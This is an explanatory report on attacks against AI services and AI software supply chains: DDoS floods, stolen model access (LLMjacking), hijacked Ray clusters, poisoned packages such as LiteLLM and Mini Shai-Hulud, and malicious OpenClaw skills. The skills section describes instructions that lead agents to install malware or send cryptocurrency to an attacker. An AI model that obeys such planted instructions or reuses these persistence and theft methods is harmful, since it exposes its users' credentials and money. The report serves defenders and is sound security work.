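Large providers often run prefill and decoding on separate machines. A very long answer then ties up a slot on the decoding side, while a repeated-token prompt slows the prefill side. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek spreads the prefill of its V3 model over 32 GPUs, which could make the imbalance between GPUs worse than on the 8-GPU servers in most of their tests. DeepSeek's load balancer can even out the work by moving experts between GPUs, but it runs only about every ten minutes, and an attack can do its damage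 in between. In their simulations, placing the most exposed experts on different GPUs reduced the imbalance by 36.7% for one DeepSeek model on 16 GPUs, but it did not help models that use only one expert per token.

These papers contain no direct measurements of how such attacks affect a large provider's other customers. Li and colleagues ran their stress tests only on university machines and kept their queries to commercial services within normal usage. They reported the problem to the providers in October 2025.

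Size protects a service less against crashes. One malformed request can stop a server no matter how many slots it has, and if the provider's routing software automatically resends failed requests, the same request could bring down several servers in turn. Large providers that have written their own serving software would not share vLLM's flaws, but many smaller services run vLLM as published and are exposed until they install the fix.

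## Which availability attacks have been recorded outside the laboratory?

Researchers ran the experiments described so far on their own servers, in simulators or within the normal limits of commercial services. Real attackers have mostly used simpler methods. They have flooded AI services with traffic, run models on stolen credentials, and taken over AI servers that their owners left open to the internet. The table lists the main cases.

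| Date | Victim | Cause, as far as established | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI | Traffic flood, according to OpenAI | About 25 hours of intermittent outages |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | Traffic floods during a surge in demand | Several days |
| August 2023 | Sourcegraph | Leaked administrator key, used to give away model access | Company cut off access the day the misuse began |
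| June to August 2024 | Permiso (a deliberate trap) | Leaked cloud key, used to run a chatbot service | Six weeks, with two days of heavy use |
| From September 2023 | Owners of exposed Ray clusters | Open servers, used to mine cryptocurrency | At least seven months |
| Reported November 2025 | Owners of exposed Ray clusters | The same weakness, with malware that spreads itself | Still active when reported |

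Victims rarely publish what an attack cost them, so most of the available cost figures are estimates by security companies.

### Traffic floods and surges in demand

A *distributed denial-of-service* (DDoS) attack sends traffic from many machines at once, often a *botnet* of computers that the attacker has hijacked. Each request can be trivial because the attack relies on volume.

According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI first reported partial outages on 7 November 2023 and a major one the next day. OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), a log of status updates, begins at 12:03 Pacific time on 8 November. OpenAI announced a fix 38 minutes later, but the outages continued. At 19:49 it attributed them to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". It closed the incident at 13:21 on 9 November. The outages also affected the API, through which other companies use OpenAI's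 models in their own products.

The Stack reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first suggested that interest in new services had far exceeded expectations. The company's engineers had made the opposite mistake when ChatGPT launched, taking real users for a DDoS attack.

Anonymous Sudan, a group that describes its motives as religious and political, claimed responsibility on Telegram, citing OpenAI's American origins and alleged cooperation with Israel. According to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2023), journalists could not verify the claim and OpenAI had not identified a source. The claim is plausible because the group had disrupted some Microsoft services that June. The evidence that an attack occurred is OpenAI's interpretation of its own traffic. OpenAI's updates do not describe the requests, so it is unclear whether they made the models run or only overloaded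 the systems in front of them.

The DeepSeek case is harder to interpret. On 27 January 2025 the company limited new registrations, blaming "large-scale malicious attacks", according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. Existing users could still log in. DeepSeek did not say what kind of attacks it faced or who was behind them. Its app was also ahead of ChatGPT in Apple's chart of free apps that week, so large numbers of real people were trying to sign up. Limiting registrations would have helped with either an attack or a surge in legitimate demand.

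Two security companies did observe attack traffic, however. TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* reports that NSFocus detected three waves against one DeepSeek address, on 25, 26 and 27 January. *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that XLab, a Chinese security company, dated the start of the attacks to 3 or 4 January and said that they escalated on 27 and 28 January, affecting registration. The two start dates do not necessarily conflict, since NSFocus's figures cover a single address. On 30 January, XLab counted over 100 times as many attack commands as two days earlier and saw at least two botnets taking part, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025).

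DeepSeek almost certainly faced flood attacks, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the disruption they caused and how much came from ordinary demand after the launch of its R1 model.

No other AI provider appears to have publicly blamed an outage in 2025 or 2026 on a flood, although attackers clearly try. *AI firms under fire as DDoS attacks surge amid global scrutiny* (Solano, 2025) reports that Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, found a 347% jump in attacks on AI platforms in September 2025. A percentage alone does not show how many attacks there were or whether any succeeded. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* lists generative AI providers among the customers that attackers targeted heavily with very large floods. The company says its systems detected and blocked these floods automatically. Cloudflare sells this protection, but its account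 would explain why frequent attacks have led to few known outages.

AI services also fail often without any known attack. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours of each other. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), the companies attributed them to a routing error at OpenAI, an infrastructure problem at Anthropic, and an outage at the Memphis computing centre of SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. OpenAI's first routing error lasted 34 minutes, while some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI said the Memphis failure affected companies that use its computing capacity, but public information does not establish a common cause.

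Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises an analysis by Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector. Ookla counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of problem reports. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, the count rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. An outage by itself is very weak evidence of an attack, and the measure also exaggerates the trend for a fast-growing service. The service's median includes earlier months when it had fewer users, so a later fault of the same severity passes the threshold more easily.

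Headlines about attacks on AI services can also mislead. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI disrupted a coordinated campaign involving more than 15,000 accounts. The campaign aimed at *distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers to train another model to imitate it. Distillation campaigns use a lot of computation, but their operators need the service to keep working.

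### Leaked keys and stolen model access

Sourcegraph, an American company that makes a code-search tool and a coding assistant, described an early case of stolen access to AI models in its incident notice. In July 2023 one of its engineers accidentally published an administrator's access key in a public code change. On 30 August somebody used the key to enter the company's administration dashboard, where they could raise the usage limits of free accounts. The intruder, or an associate, had built an app that passed requests through Sourcegraph to the language models behind its assistant. Members of the public could open a free account and ask the intruder for a higher limit.

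Sourcegraph noticed the jump in usage the same day and shut the intruder out. It also temporarily lowered the limits for all free users, so legitimate users lost capacity because of the theft.

Sysdig, a cloud-security company, coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024. TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers* describes the campaign Sysdig found. The attackers broke in through a known flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, and searched for cloud credentials. They used a script to test credentials for ten AI services. The tests ran no real queries and checked only what each credential allowed and what its quotas were, which also kept the bill low until the attackers were ready to use the account.

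Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day. This was a calculation of the worst case for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model sold through Amazon's cloud. Sysdig assumed that the thief would use the full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in four of Amazon's regions, all day, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens:

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

The average price is based on equal amounts of input and output. Chat traffic usually contains much more input, because the model processes the whole conversation again at each turn. With nine input tokens for each output token, the same quota would cost about $27,600 a day. Sysdig later put the potential loss above $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model. Losses would reach these figures only if the thief had enough customers to use the entire quota all day and night and the owner did not notice.

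Sysdig pointed out that a thief who uses up the quota also locks out the owner. Providers count every request made with an account's credentials against the same limit. Suppose the limit is 500,000 tokens a minute, the owner needs 100,000 and the thief requests 900,000. The total is twice the limit, so if the provider refuses both users' requests at the same rate, half of the owner's requests fail. The owner's applications receive the same errors as during a busy period, so the theft can look like a capacity problem. Cancelling the stolen key ends the theft, but any application that uses the key stops working until it is given a new one.

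### What a deliberately leaked key attracted

Permiso, another cloud-security company, set a trap to find out what thieves do with such access. It created an account on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and published the access key on GitHub on 25 June 2024, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. Attackers tried the key within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, when they sent more than 75,000 prompts in two days, mostly to Claude 3 Sonnet.

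Most of the prompts were sexual role-play with fictional characters, and a small percentage involved child sexual abuse. Permiso concluded that the thief was probably using the account to run a chatbot service. It tentatively linked the traffic to a particular service because many character names matched, but anyone can copy those characters, and the service denied any connection.

Amazon warned Permiso about the leaked key on the day it appeared. On 1 August it applied an automatic restriction for compromised keys, but this did not yet cover Bedrock. The account lost access to the models on 6 August, and on 2 October Amazon extended the restriction to several of the functions that the thieves had used. An attentive owner would not have let this go on for six weeks, since they could have cancelled the key after the first warning. Amazon responded that its services had worked as designed and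 that Permiso had deliberately ignored good security practice.

The honeypot's traffic was also far below Sysdig's worst case. If each prompt had 3,000 tokens and each reply 300, 75,000 prompts would have cost about $1,000, or about $500 a day, at Claude 3 Sonnet's list price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The real token counts could differ several-fold, and a thief with more customers or a larger account quota could spend much more.

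Reselling has since become more organised. In January 2026, Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, described an operation it called Bizarre Bazaar. Automated scanners searched for exposed or poorly protected AI servers, and a website resold access at a discount. Pillar's own bait servers recorded about 35,000 attack sessions during December 2025 and January 2026. These sessions show how actively attackers search, but not how many companies lost money. Thieves can also get credentials in bulk from compromised software, as they did in 2026 through LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway.

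### Hijacked computing clusters

Some attackers take over the machines that run AI systems. *Ray* is an open-source framework that spreads AI training and other heavy computing work over a *cluster*, a group of connected computers. Part of its software runs jobs without requiring a password, so anyone who can reach it over the internet can run their own programs on the cluster.

Researchers reported this as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that classification because it intends Ray to run only inside a trusted network. Many security scanners therefore did not flag it, and operators who had exposed a cluster by mistake might not have received a warning.

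In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting these clusters since September 2023, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The attackers installed software that mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords and keys, including credentials for AI services that could be used for LLMjacking.

Oligo reported a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, in November 2025. This time the malware spread from one cluster to the next. It also removed rival mining software and limited itself to about 60% of a machine's processing power to avoid notice. On a machine that was already fully busy, losing 60% of capacity would make the owner's work take up to two and a half times as long. The attackers could also use the hijacked machines to launch DDoS attacks on others. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the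 first campaign, but did not establish that attackers had taken over all of them.

### Has anyone used a crafted long-output prompt?

There appears to be no public record of a real attack that exhausted an AI service with a crafted prompt like those in Engorgio, OverThink or ReasoningBomb. Three organizations that track such attacks provide more specific evidence.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) gives each attack technique a *maturity* label. "Feasible" means researchers have shown that the technique works. "Demonstrated" means somebody has shown it against a realistic system, for example in a security exercise. "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. In the July 2026 release, Cost Harvesting and its three sub-techniques carry the lowest label, Feasible, and Denial of AI Service carries Demonstrated. Training-data poisoning, copying a model through its answers, and hiding malware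 in model files all carry Realized.

These labels seem cautious. The Denial of AI Service entry covers floods of requests, and OpenAI publicly attributed its 2023 outages to such a flood. MITRE may regard that as an ordinary attack on a website, or may not have added the case to its catalogue. Either way, a label below Realized does not prove that no such attack has happened.

SC Media reports that Forcepoint had not yet seen a real example of the attack it simulated, in which a poisoned source keeps giving an agent new topics to research. The simulated run cost $10, at an assumed two cents a call. Forcepoint predicted that a real agent without a limit could spend far more.

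The third source is OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, in which unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributed the rise to the resources and costs involved in dealing with the problem, so the higher ranking doesn't show that such attacks became more common.

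In its announcement of the 2026 edition of the list, OWASP (2026) says that it tested expert opinion against thousands of real cases. Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, says in the same announcement that expert opinion and the incident record match most clearly on *excessive agency*, which means giving an AI application more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. The announcement gives no incident count for unbounded consumption. A count would be hard to interpret because OWASP's category includes copying a model, so a distillation campaign could be counted without making any service slower.

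The rankings do not follow incident numbers closely either. Prompt injection is first on the list, but OWASP says it would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone. According to OWASP, security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That explanation fits unbounded consumption less well. Forcepoint complains that nobody is responsible for model costs, which suggests that teams watch them less closely than they watch for injected instructions.

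### Why such attacks might go unreported

Jyotika Singh, a researcher at Forcepoint, argues that security teams rarely look at cloud bills, while finance teams rarely look at prompts or how agents work. Both can therefore miss an attack that only raises costs. The software that security teams use to search for stolen data or injected instructions doesn't include spending figures. Attacks such as OverThink, which leave the answer correct, would be especially easy to miss.

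Even a company that notices a high bill may not be able to explain it. Long reasoning could come from a hostile prompt, a difficult question, a change of model or an agent stuck in a loop, and the company cannot check which unless it has kept the prompts. The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour did so by accident, but a company that had only the bill might easily have suspected an attack.

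Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about attacks. Andriani (2026), in *If it looks like a DDoS attack*, argues that calling an outage an attack brings questions from regulators, investors and customers, while a "technical issue" sounds like maintenance. He wrote after outages at Microsoft, several American banks and the Federal Aviation Administration over five days in November 2026. The organisations said they had no sign of an attack, which he points out is a weaker claim than having ruled one out.

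Andriani runs a company that sells DDoS testing, and he presents no evidence that any of the three outages was an attack. The evidence on one of them, at the FAA, suggests that it was not. The US transportation secretary said data had overloaded the FAA's network equipment after a newly installed router made about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A misconfigured machine can thus have much the same effect as an attacker, although the head of the FAA said this did not fully explain the failure.

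A provider that has bought too little capacity may prefer to blame attackers for an outage, so a public claim of an attack needs independent evidence, such as the traffic that NSFocus and XLab observed in DeepSeek's case.

Attackers may also have had little use for crafted prompts. Someone who wants to take a website offline can use a botnet without knowing anything about the model behind the site. Someone who wants money can resell stolen access, whereas making a chatbot write 30,000 useless tokens earns nothing unless the attacker can extort the victim or benefits from harming a competitor. Crafted prompts would be most attractive to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed or who cannot get past a provider's defences against floods.

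Under-reporting explains the absence of small attacks from the record better than the absence of large ones. A poisoned web page that adds 14 cents to each of a few thousand requests could easily go unnoticed. If crafted prompts had taken a major chatbot offline for a day, millions of people would have noticed, and engineers investigating the outage would probably have found the unusual requests. The company might still have withheld the cause, but only if every engineer, customer and outside investigator who knew it also kept quiet.

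## How does a poisoned package get into AI software?

In most of the recorded thefts, somebody had leaked a key or left a server open to the internet. A poisoned package lets an attacker reach machines even when nobody has made either mistake, because developers unknowingly install the malicious code, which runs with whatever access they have.

Most known payloads steal credentials, and attackers rarely aim to stop a service. Victims usually lose availability during the cleanup, when they isolate machines, replace keys and halt releases. Of the four main cases below, only the Ultralytics attack directly took computing capacity from users.

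| Case | How the malicious code got in | What it did | What became unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | The same package name on two registries | Copied files and keys | PyTorch's test builds, during cleanup |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | A tampered build, then a leftover publishing token | Mined cryptocurrency | Processor time on users' machines |
| OpenClaw skills, February 2026 | An open marketplace for agent add-ons | Stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets | No outage reported |
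| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | A tampered build, then stolen publishing credentials | Stole credentials, spread itself, threatened to delete files | Victims' releases and deployments, during cleanup |

### Two packages with one name

PyTorch is an open-source framework for building and running neural networks. Besides its stable releases, it publishes *nightly* builds, test versions for people who want the newest code. In late 2022 these depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in a registry of its own. (It has nothing to do with Nvidia's Triton server software.)

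An attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch explains that pip, the installer, could find that name both on PyPI and in PyTorch's own package index, and it took the copy from PyPI. Security researchers call this *dependency confusion*. The attacker didn't need to break into PyTorch or steal a password, and users who followed the normal installation steps on Linux got the malicious package.

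The fake package contained a program that collected SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and environment variables (settings where developers often store keys). It sent this data in encrypted DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up internet addresses. The program ran only when other code imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed the package probably lost nothing. According to Wiz (2022), the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

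Users were exposed from 25 to 30 December. PyTorch then withdrew every nightly package that depended on torchtriton and told affected users to uninstall PyTorch and its companion packages. It also renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. Users of the stable releases were unaffected, so the loss of availability was small.

### A clean repository and an infected release

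Ultralytics makes a widely used Python package for computer vision. Between 4 and 7 December 2024 an attacker got four malicious versions of it onto PyPI, but a developer reading the project's public source code would have found nothing wrong.

The project built its releases with GitHub Actions, a service that runs release pipelines. A pipeline can save time by reusing a *cache* of files from an earlier run. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker targeted this cache, so the malicious code entered during the build. The pipeline then published the result as a normal release.

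The first malicious version of Ultralytics stayed available for over 12 hours, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). The next release, published three and a half hours after that version was removed, was also malicious and stayed up for an hour. Two days later the attacker published two more versions directly, using a publishing token that the project had probably stopped needing but had never revoked. The first of these stayed up for about eight hours.

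PyPI could tell the two rounds apart because it keeps *attestations*, signed records of which pipeline published a release. Only the first two of the four versions had them.

The payload was XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024, *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*). One user complained of spikes to 100% processor use (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). If a miner and a legitimate job compete for every processor core, each gets roughly half, and the job takes about twice as long. Work on a GPU can slow down too, because the ordinary processor usually loads and prepares the images.

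Malware that mines cryptocurrency is easier to notice than malware that steals keys, because mining has to run for hours to earn anything, while copying a key takes moments and leaves the machine working normally. Plushcap's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*, a summary of Snyk's analysis, credits the first detection of the Ultralytics attack to Google Colab, which runs users' code on Google's machines and automatically checks for abuse. The attackers behind ShadowRay 2.0 throttled their miners to avoid this kind of detection.

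### A worm that publishes itself

A stolen publishing token lets an attacker infect more packages, whose users may hold publishing tokens of their own. The Shai-Hulud worm, which first appeared in September 2025, automated this on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It stole a token, listed every package the token could publish, added its code to each and republished them, as Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes.

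On 11 May 2026 a new version, Mini Shai-Hulud, hit TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. A group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility. The attack began with a tampered cache, as at Ultralytics:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. The project's automatic checks ran the proposed code and let it write to the project's build cache.
2. About eight hours later a maintainer merged a legitimate change. This started the release pipeline, which loaded the attacker's files from the cache.
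3. The malicious code read short-lived identity tokens from the build machine's memory. These prove to npm that a release comes from the right pipeline, so the code could exchange them for permission to publish.
4. It published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

Short-lived tokens are meant to replace long-lived ones like the token Ultralytics had forgotten to revoke. They did not help here because the attacker was already inside the pipeline when it received them. The malicious versions also carried valid attestations, because an attestation shows which pipeline produced a package, and TanStack's own pipeline had produced these.

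The worm searched for more credentials wherever it ran. Akamai counts over 1,000 file locations on the worm's search list, including those for cloud accounts, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that the campaign affected more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages.

One of the two on PyPI was mistralai, the Python library for calling the French company Mistral's language models. Mistral (2026) traced the compromise to an affected developer device and found no impact on its infrastructure. The worm also published infected versions of Mistral's JavaScript libraries, but these referred to a file that did not exist, so the malicious code could not run.

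The Python version, 2.4.6, did work. Importing it on Linux downloaded and started a second program, whose file name imitated Transformers, a popular library for running AI models. Version 2.4.6 stayed on PyPI for about three hours. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026) notes that the project's source repository contains no commit or release run for that version, so the attacker seems to have bypassed the pipeline, as in the second round at Ultralytics.

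Microsoft found that the second program mainly stole credentials, avoided Russian-language systems and could delete a machine's files under certain geographic conditions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Mistral AI and TanStack packages may have exposed GitHub* (2026). At that point Microsoft had not attributed the package to Mini Shai-Hulud. Mistral does attribute it to Mini Shai-Hulud, as does the entry from Google's open-source security team in OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026).

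### What the cleanup cost

The Mini Shai-Hulud malware left a small program on the victim's machine that checked every minute whether GitHub still accepted a token it had stolen. If the token had stopped working, the program deleted the user's home directory. A company that finds a stolen credential normally revokes it at once, which in this case would trigger the deletion.

Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes how the software company planned around this. Infinum says the program kept checking for 24 hours. Before changing any credentials, the company told all its engineers not to revoke tokens or stop suspicious processes themselves. It then scanned every machine centrally and found none infected. If it had found one, it would have disconnected the machine from the network and copied its contents before replacing any keys. Waiting to revoke a stolen token protects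 the files but gives the thief more time to use it.

OpenAI and Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, both had infections and replaced credentials. Neither reported a wiped machine, and their losses came from the cleanup.

At OpenAI the malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence of access to customer data or production systems. The company still replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the deployment of new code. It also replaced the certificates stored there, which prove that an app comes from OpenAI. As a result, everyone using OpenAI's Mac apps had to update by 12 June, after which older versions might stop working. OpenAI waited a month to revoke the old certificate so that fewer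 users would find their apps blocked.

The malware ran on Grafana Labs' build machines at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, about a minute after the first bad TanStack versions appeared. The company replaced the credentials it believed were exposed but missed one. Somebody used that credential to copy all the company's code, then demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company suspended all its GitHub applications and, on 18 May, froze all non-critical changes to its code and deployments. Just over eight days later, it began lifting the freeze one repository at a time, after reviewing each. Meanwhile, staff scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering.

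Grafana's cloud service and its customers' production systems were unaffected, but the company lost more than a week of normal development because it could not be sure what the thief had changed.

On the evening of 12 May somebody published the worm's code, so other attackers can now adapt it.

### Skills that ask the user to install malware

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, where it can execute commands and change files. Users extend it with skills, which may include scripts as well as instructions and mostly come from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills there, according to The Hacker News (2026).

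Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Many posed as cryptocurrency tools or video summarisers, and some used misspellings of ClawHub's name. Their instructions required the user to first install a "prerequisite", which was the malware.

*From Automation to Infection* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, examines a skill that claimed to provide financial data. No antivirus engine flagged the skill, because its package contained almost no code. The skill's instructions sent Windows users to a trojan and Mac users to a variant of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. VirusTotal attributed 314 malicious skills to the same publisher.

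Such a skill works without a software flaw, as long as the user or the agent follows its instructions. The user might paste a command into a terminal, or the agent might run the command itself after reading the skill.

These skills stole from their victims and are not known to have caused an outage. The Windows trojan could capture API keys, including those the agent already used, and at least one skill sent the agent's own credentials to an outside website. If the stolen credentials included a key for a paid language model, the thief could use it for LLMjacking, and the owner would first notice the infection through a high bill or an exhausted quota.

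PolySwarm, a security vendor, says the number of malicious skills later rose to 824 as the marketplace passed 10,700 skills. The number more than doubled while the share fell to about 8%, though counts by different companies are hard to compare.

ClawHub began screening skills automatically. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked between February and May. One began with a malicious command followed by 22 MB of padding, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. Another made agents send cryptocurrency to its operator's wallet. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

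### Package names that models invent

Coding models sometimes recommend a package that does not exist. An attacker can ask models for code, note the package names they invent and register one on a public registry. Anyone who later follows the same suggestion installs the attacker's code. This is often called *slopsquatting*.

For *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. At least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models, and 21.7% of those recommended by open models, did not exist. The attack also depends on a model inventing the same name again. When the team repeated a set of prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names appeared every time.

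These figures are for models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may invent fewer names. The team measured how often models invent package names and did not count attacks. An attacker would also need a name that enough people receive and install, and the harm would depend on the payload. The risk is greater with agents that install packages without asking, because nobody checks the name first.

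### Why AI software is exposed

Only malicious skills and invented package names depend on AI. TanStack is a general web library, and dependency confusion and tampered builds work against any software. But several features of AI projects make these older methods more effective or more profitable.

AI projects tend to have many dependencies, including transitive ones, which are installed because another package needs them. People who installed PyTorch's nightly builds got torchtriton this way. Suppose, for illustration, that each package has a 0.1% chance of being compromised each year, independently of the others. A project with 20 packages then has about a 2% chance of including a compromised one, and a project with 200 has about an 18% chance. The independence assumption fails when a worm spreads, because one infection leads to others.

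Developers also want new versions quickly, since new models and features often need them. Malicious releases usually don't last long. Infinum estimates that the security community caught most of Mini Shai-Hulud's infected versions within 12 to 36 hours, so people who install a release on the day it appears are most at risk. Automated builds can install one within minutes, as they did at Grafana Labs.

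AI work often runs on expensive machines that stay on all day, which makes them attractive targets for cryptocurrency mining. Owners expect these machines to be busy, so they may take longer to notice mining software there than on an office laptop.

Finally, one machine often holds many credentials. An AI gateway does so by design, and a developer's computer may contain credentials for GitHub, cloud accounts, package registries and several model providers. The LiteLLM gateway escaped the compromise of the mistralai library only because it calls Mistral's service directly instead of through that library.

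Malware can also hide in the settings of coding agents. Mini Shai-Hulud added itself to the settings of Claude Code and the code editor VS Code. According to Akamai, those additions remain after the developer uninstalls the infected package. A developer who removes only the package may believe the machine is clean, but the malware can run again the next time they open the project.

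## What happened in the two LiteLLM compromises of 2026?

Attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM in March 2026, and somebody did so again in October. The mistralai compromise in May did not affect LiteLLM.

LiteLLM is open-source software from BerriAI, which also trades under the product's name. It accepts requests in a single format and translates them for more than 100 language models, according to Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* (2026). Developers can build it into an application as a library, or an organisation can run it as an AI gateway that all its applications call. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports 97 million downloads a month, although that includes every automated build that fetches a fresh copy. Wiz found the software in 36% of the cloud environments it has data on.

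The security company Check Point warned in TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* that the provider keys in a gateway give "direct, billable access" with no further login. Gateways often store cloud credentials and database passwords alongside these keys.

An attacker who controls the gateway can also decide who uses it. Check Point found a flaw that let any user, even one with read-only access, replace the administrators' credentials and lock them out. In June, CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting another LiteLLM flaw, which let anyone with a gateway key run commands on the gateway's host machine, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026).

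An attacker has to reach a vulnerable gateway to use flaws like these. The March and October attacks had a much wider reach because they put malicious code in LiteLLM's own releases, exposing anyone who installed one.

### March: from a security scanner to the release pipeline

The March attack began with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many release pipelines run it automatically in the same environment as their credentials.

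Intruders had stolen a privileged access token from the Trivy project. Its team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced the project's credentials, but did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. Aqua explained that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new credentials during the few days the replacement took, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*.

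On 19 March TeamPCP, the group that later claimed Mini Shai-Hulud, published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. It also redirected nearly all the version labels of Trivy's add-on for GitHub to malicious code. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* counts 76 of 77 labels, while BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) counts 75 of 76. As a result, even pipelines that used the label of an older version got the malicious code. The code stole credentials before the normal scan ran, so the pipelines appeared to finish as usual.

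LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the install command named no version and the pipeline checked no hash, so it fetched the newest release, which was malicious. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name two further causes in *Security Townhall Updates*. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and other registries. Trivy could therefore read these credentials, although it did not need them.

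TeamPCP compromised tools from another security company, Checkmarx, on 23 March. The next day at 10:39 UTC it uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and soon after, version 1.82.8. As in the second round at Ultralytics, the attackers uploaded the packages directly, so the project's GitHub repository had no matching release.

Both versions stole SSH keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, they could also spread through *Kubernetes*, software that manages programs across a group of machines, and install a back door that checked for more programs to run.

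### How the malware gave itself away

In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid their code in the part of LiteLLM that runs the gateway, so it ran only when a program loaded that part. In version 1.82.8, they also added a startup file.

Each time Python starts, it checks the folder of installed packages for ".pth" files, which normally list other folders to search for code. Python also runs any line in these files that begins with an import command, which some legitimate tools use to set themselves up. An attacker who gets such a file into the folder can therefore run code every time Python starts there, even for a program that has nothing to do with the infected package. Installing LiteLLM 1.82.8 was enough for the malicious code to run the next time Python started, as Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*.

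The startup file made the theft more reliable, but it also exposed the attack. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malicious code launched a new Python process to do its work. Each new process read the same startup file, ran the same code and launched another process, creating a *fork bomb*. Snyk concludes that the attackers did not intend this.

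How fast a fork bomb fills a computer's memory depends on how many processes each one launches. Suppose each process uses 10 MB of memory and takes a twentieth of a second to start, so a computer with 16 GB runs out at about 1,600 processes. If each process launches one more, this takes about 80 seconds. If each launches two, the number doubles every round and passes 1,600 in the eleventh, after about half a second. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) calls the growth exponential, which would need more than one new process each time. Snyk describes a single new process, which fits the slower case better.

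Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, was the first to report the problem. He was testing an add-on for Cursor, an AI code editor. The add-on installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, according to *Anatomy of a supply chain attack* (2026), a developer's blog post. Shortly after Python started, his computer ran out of memory and stopped responding.

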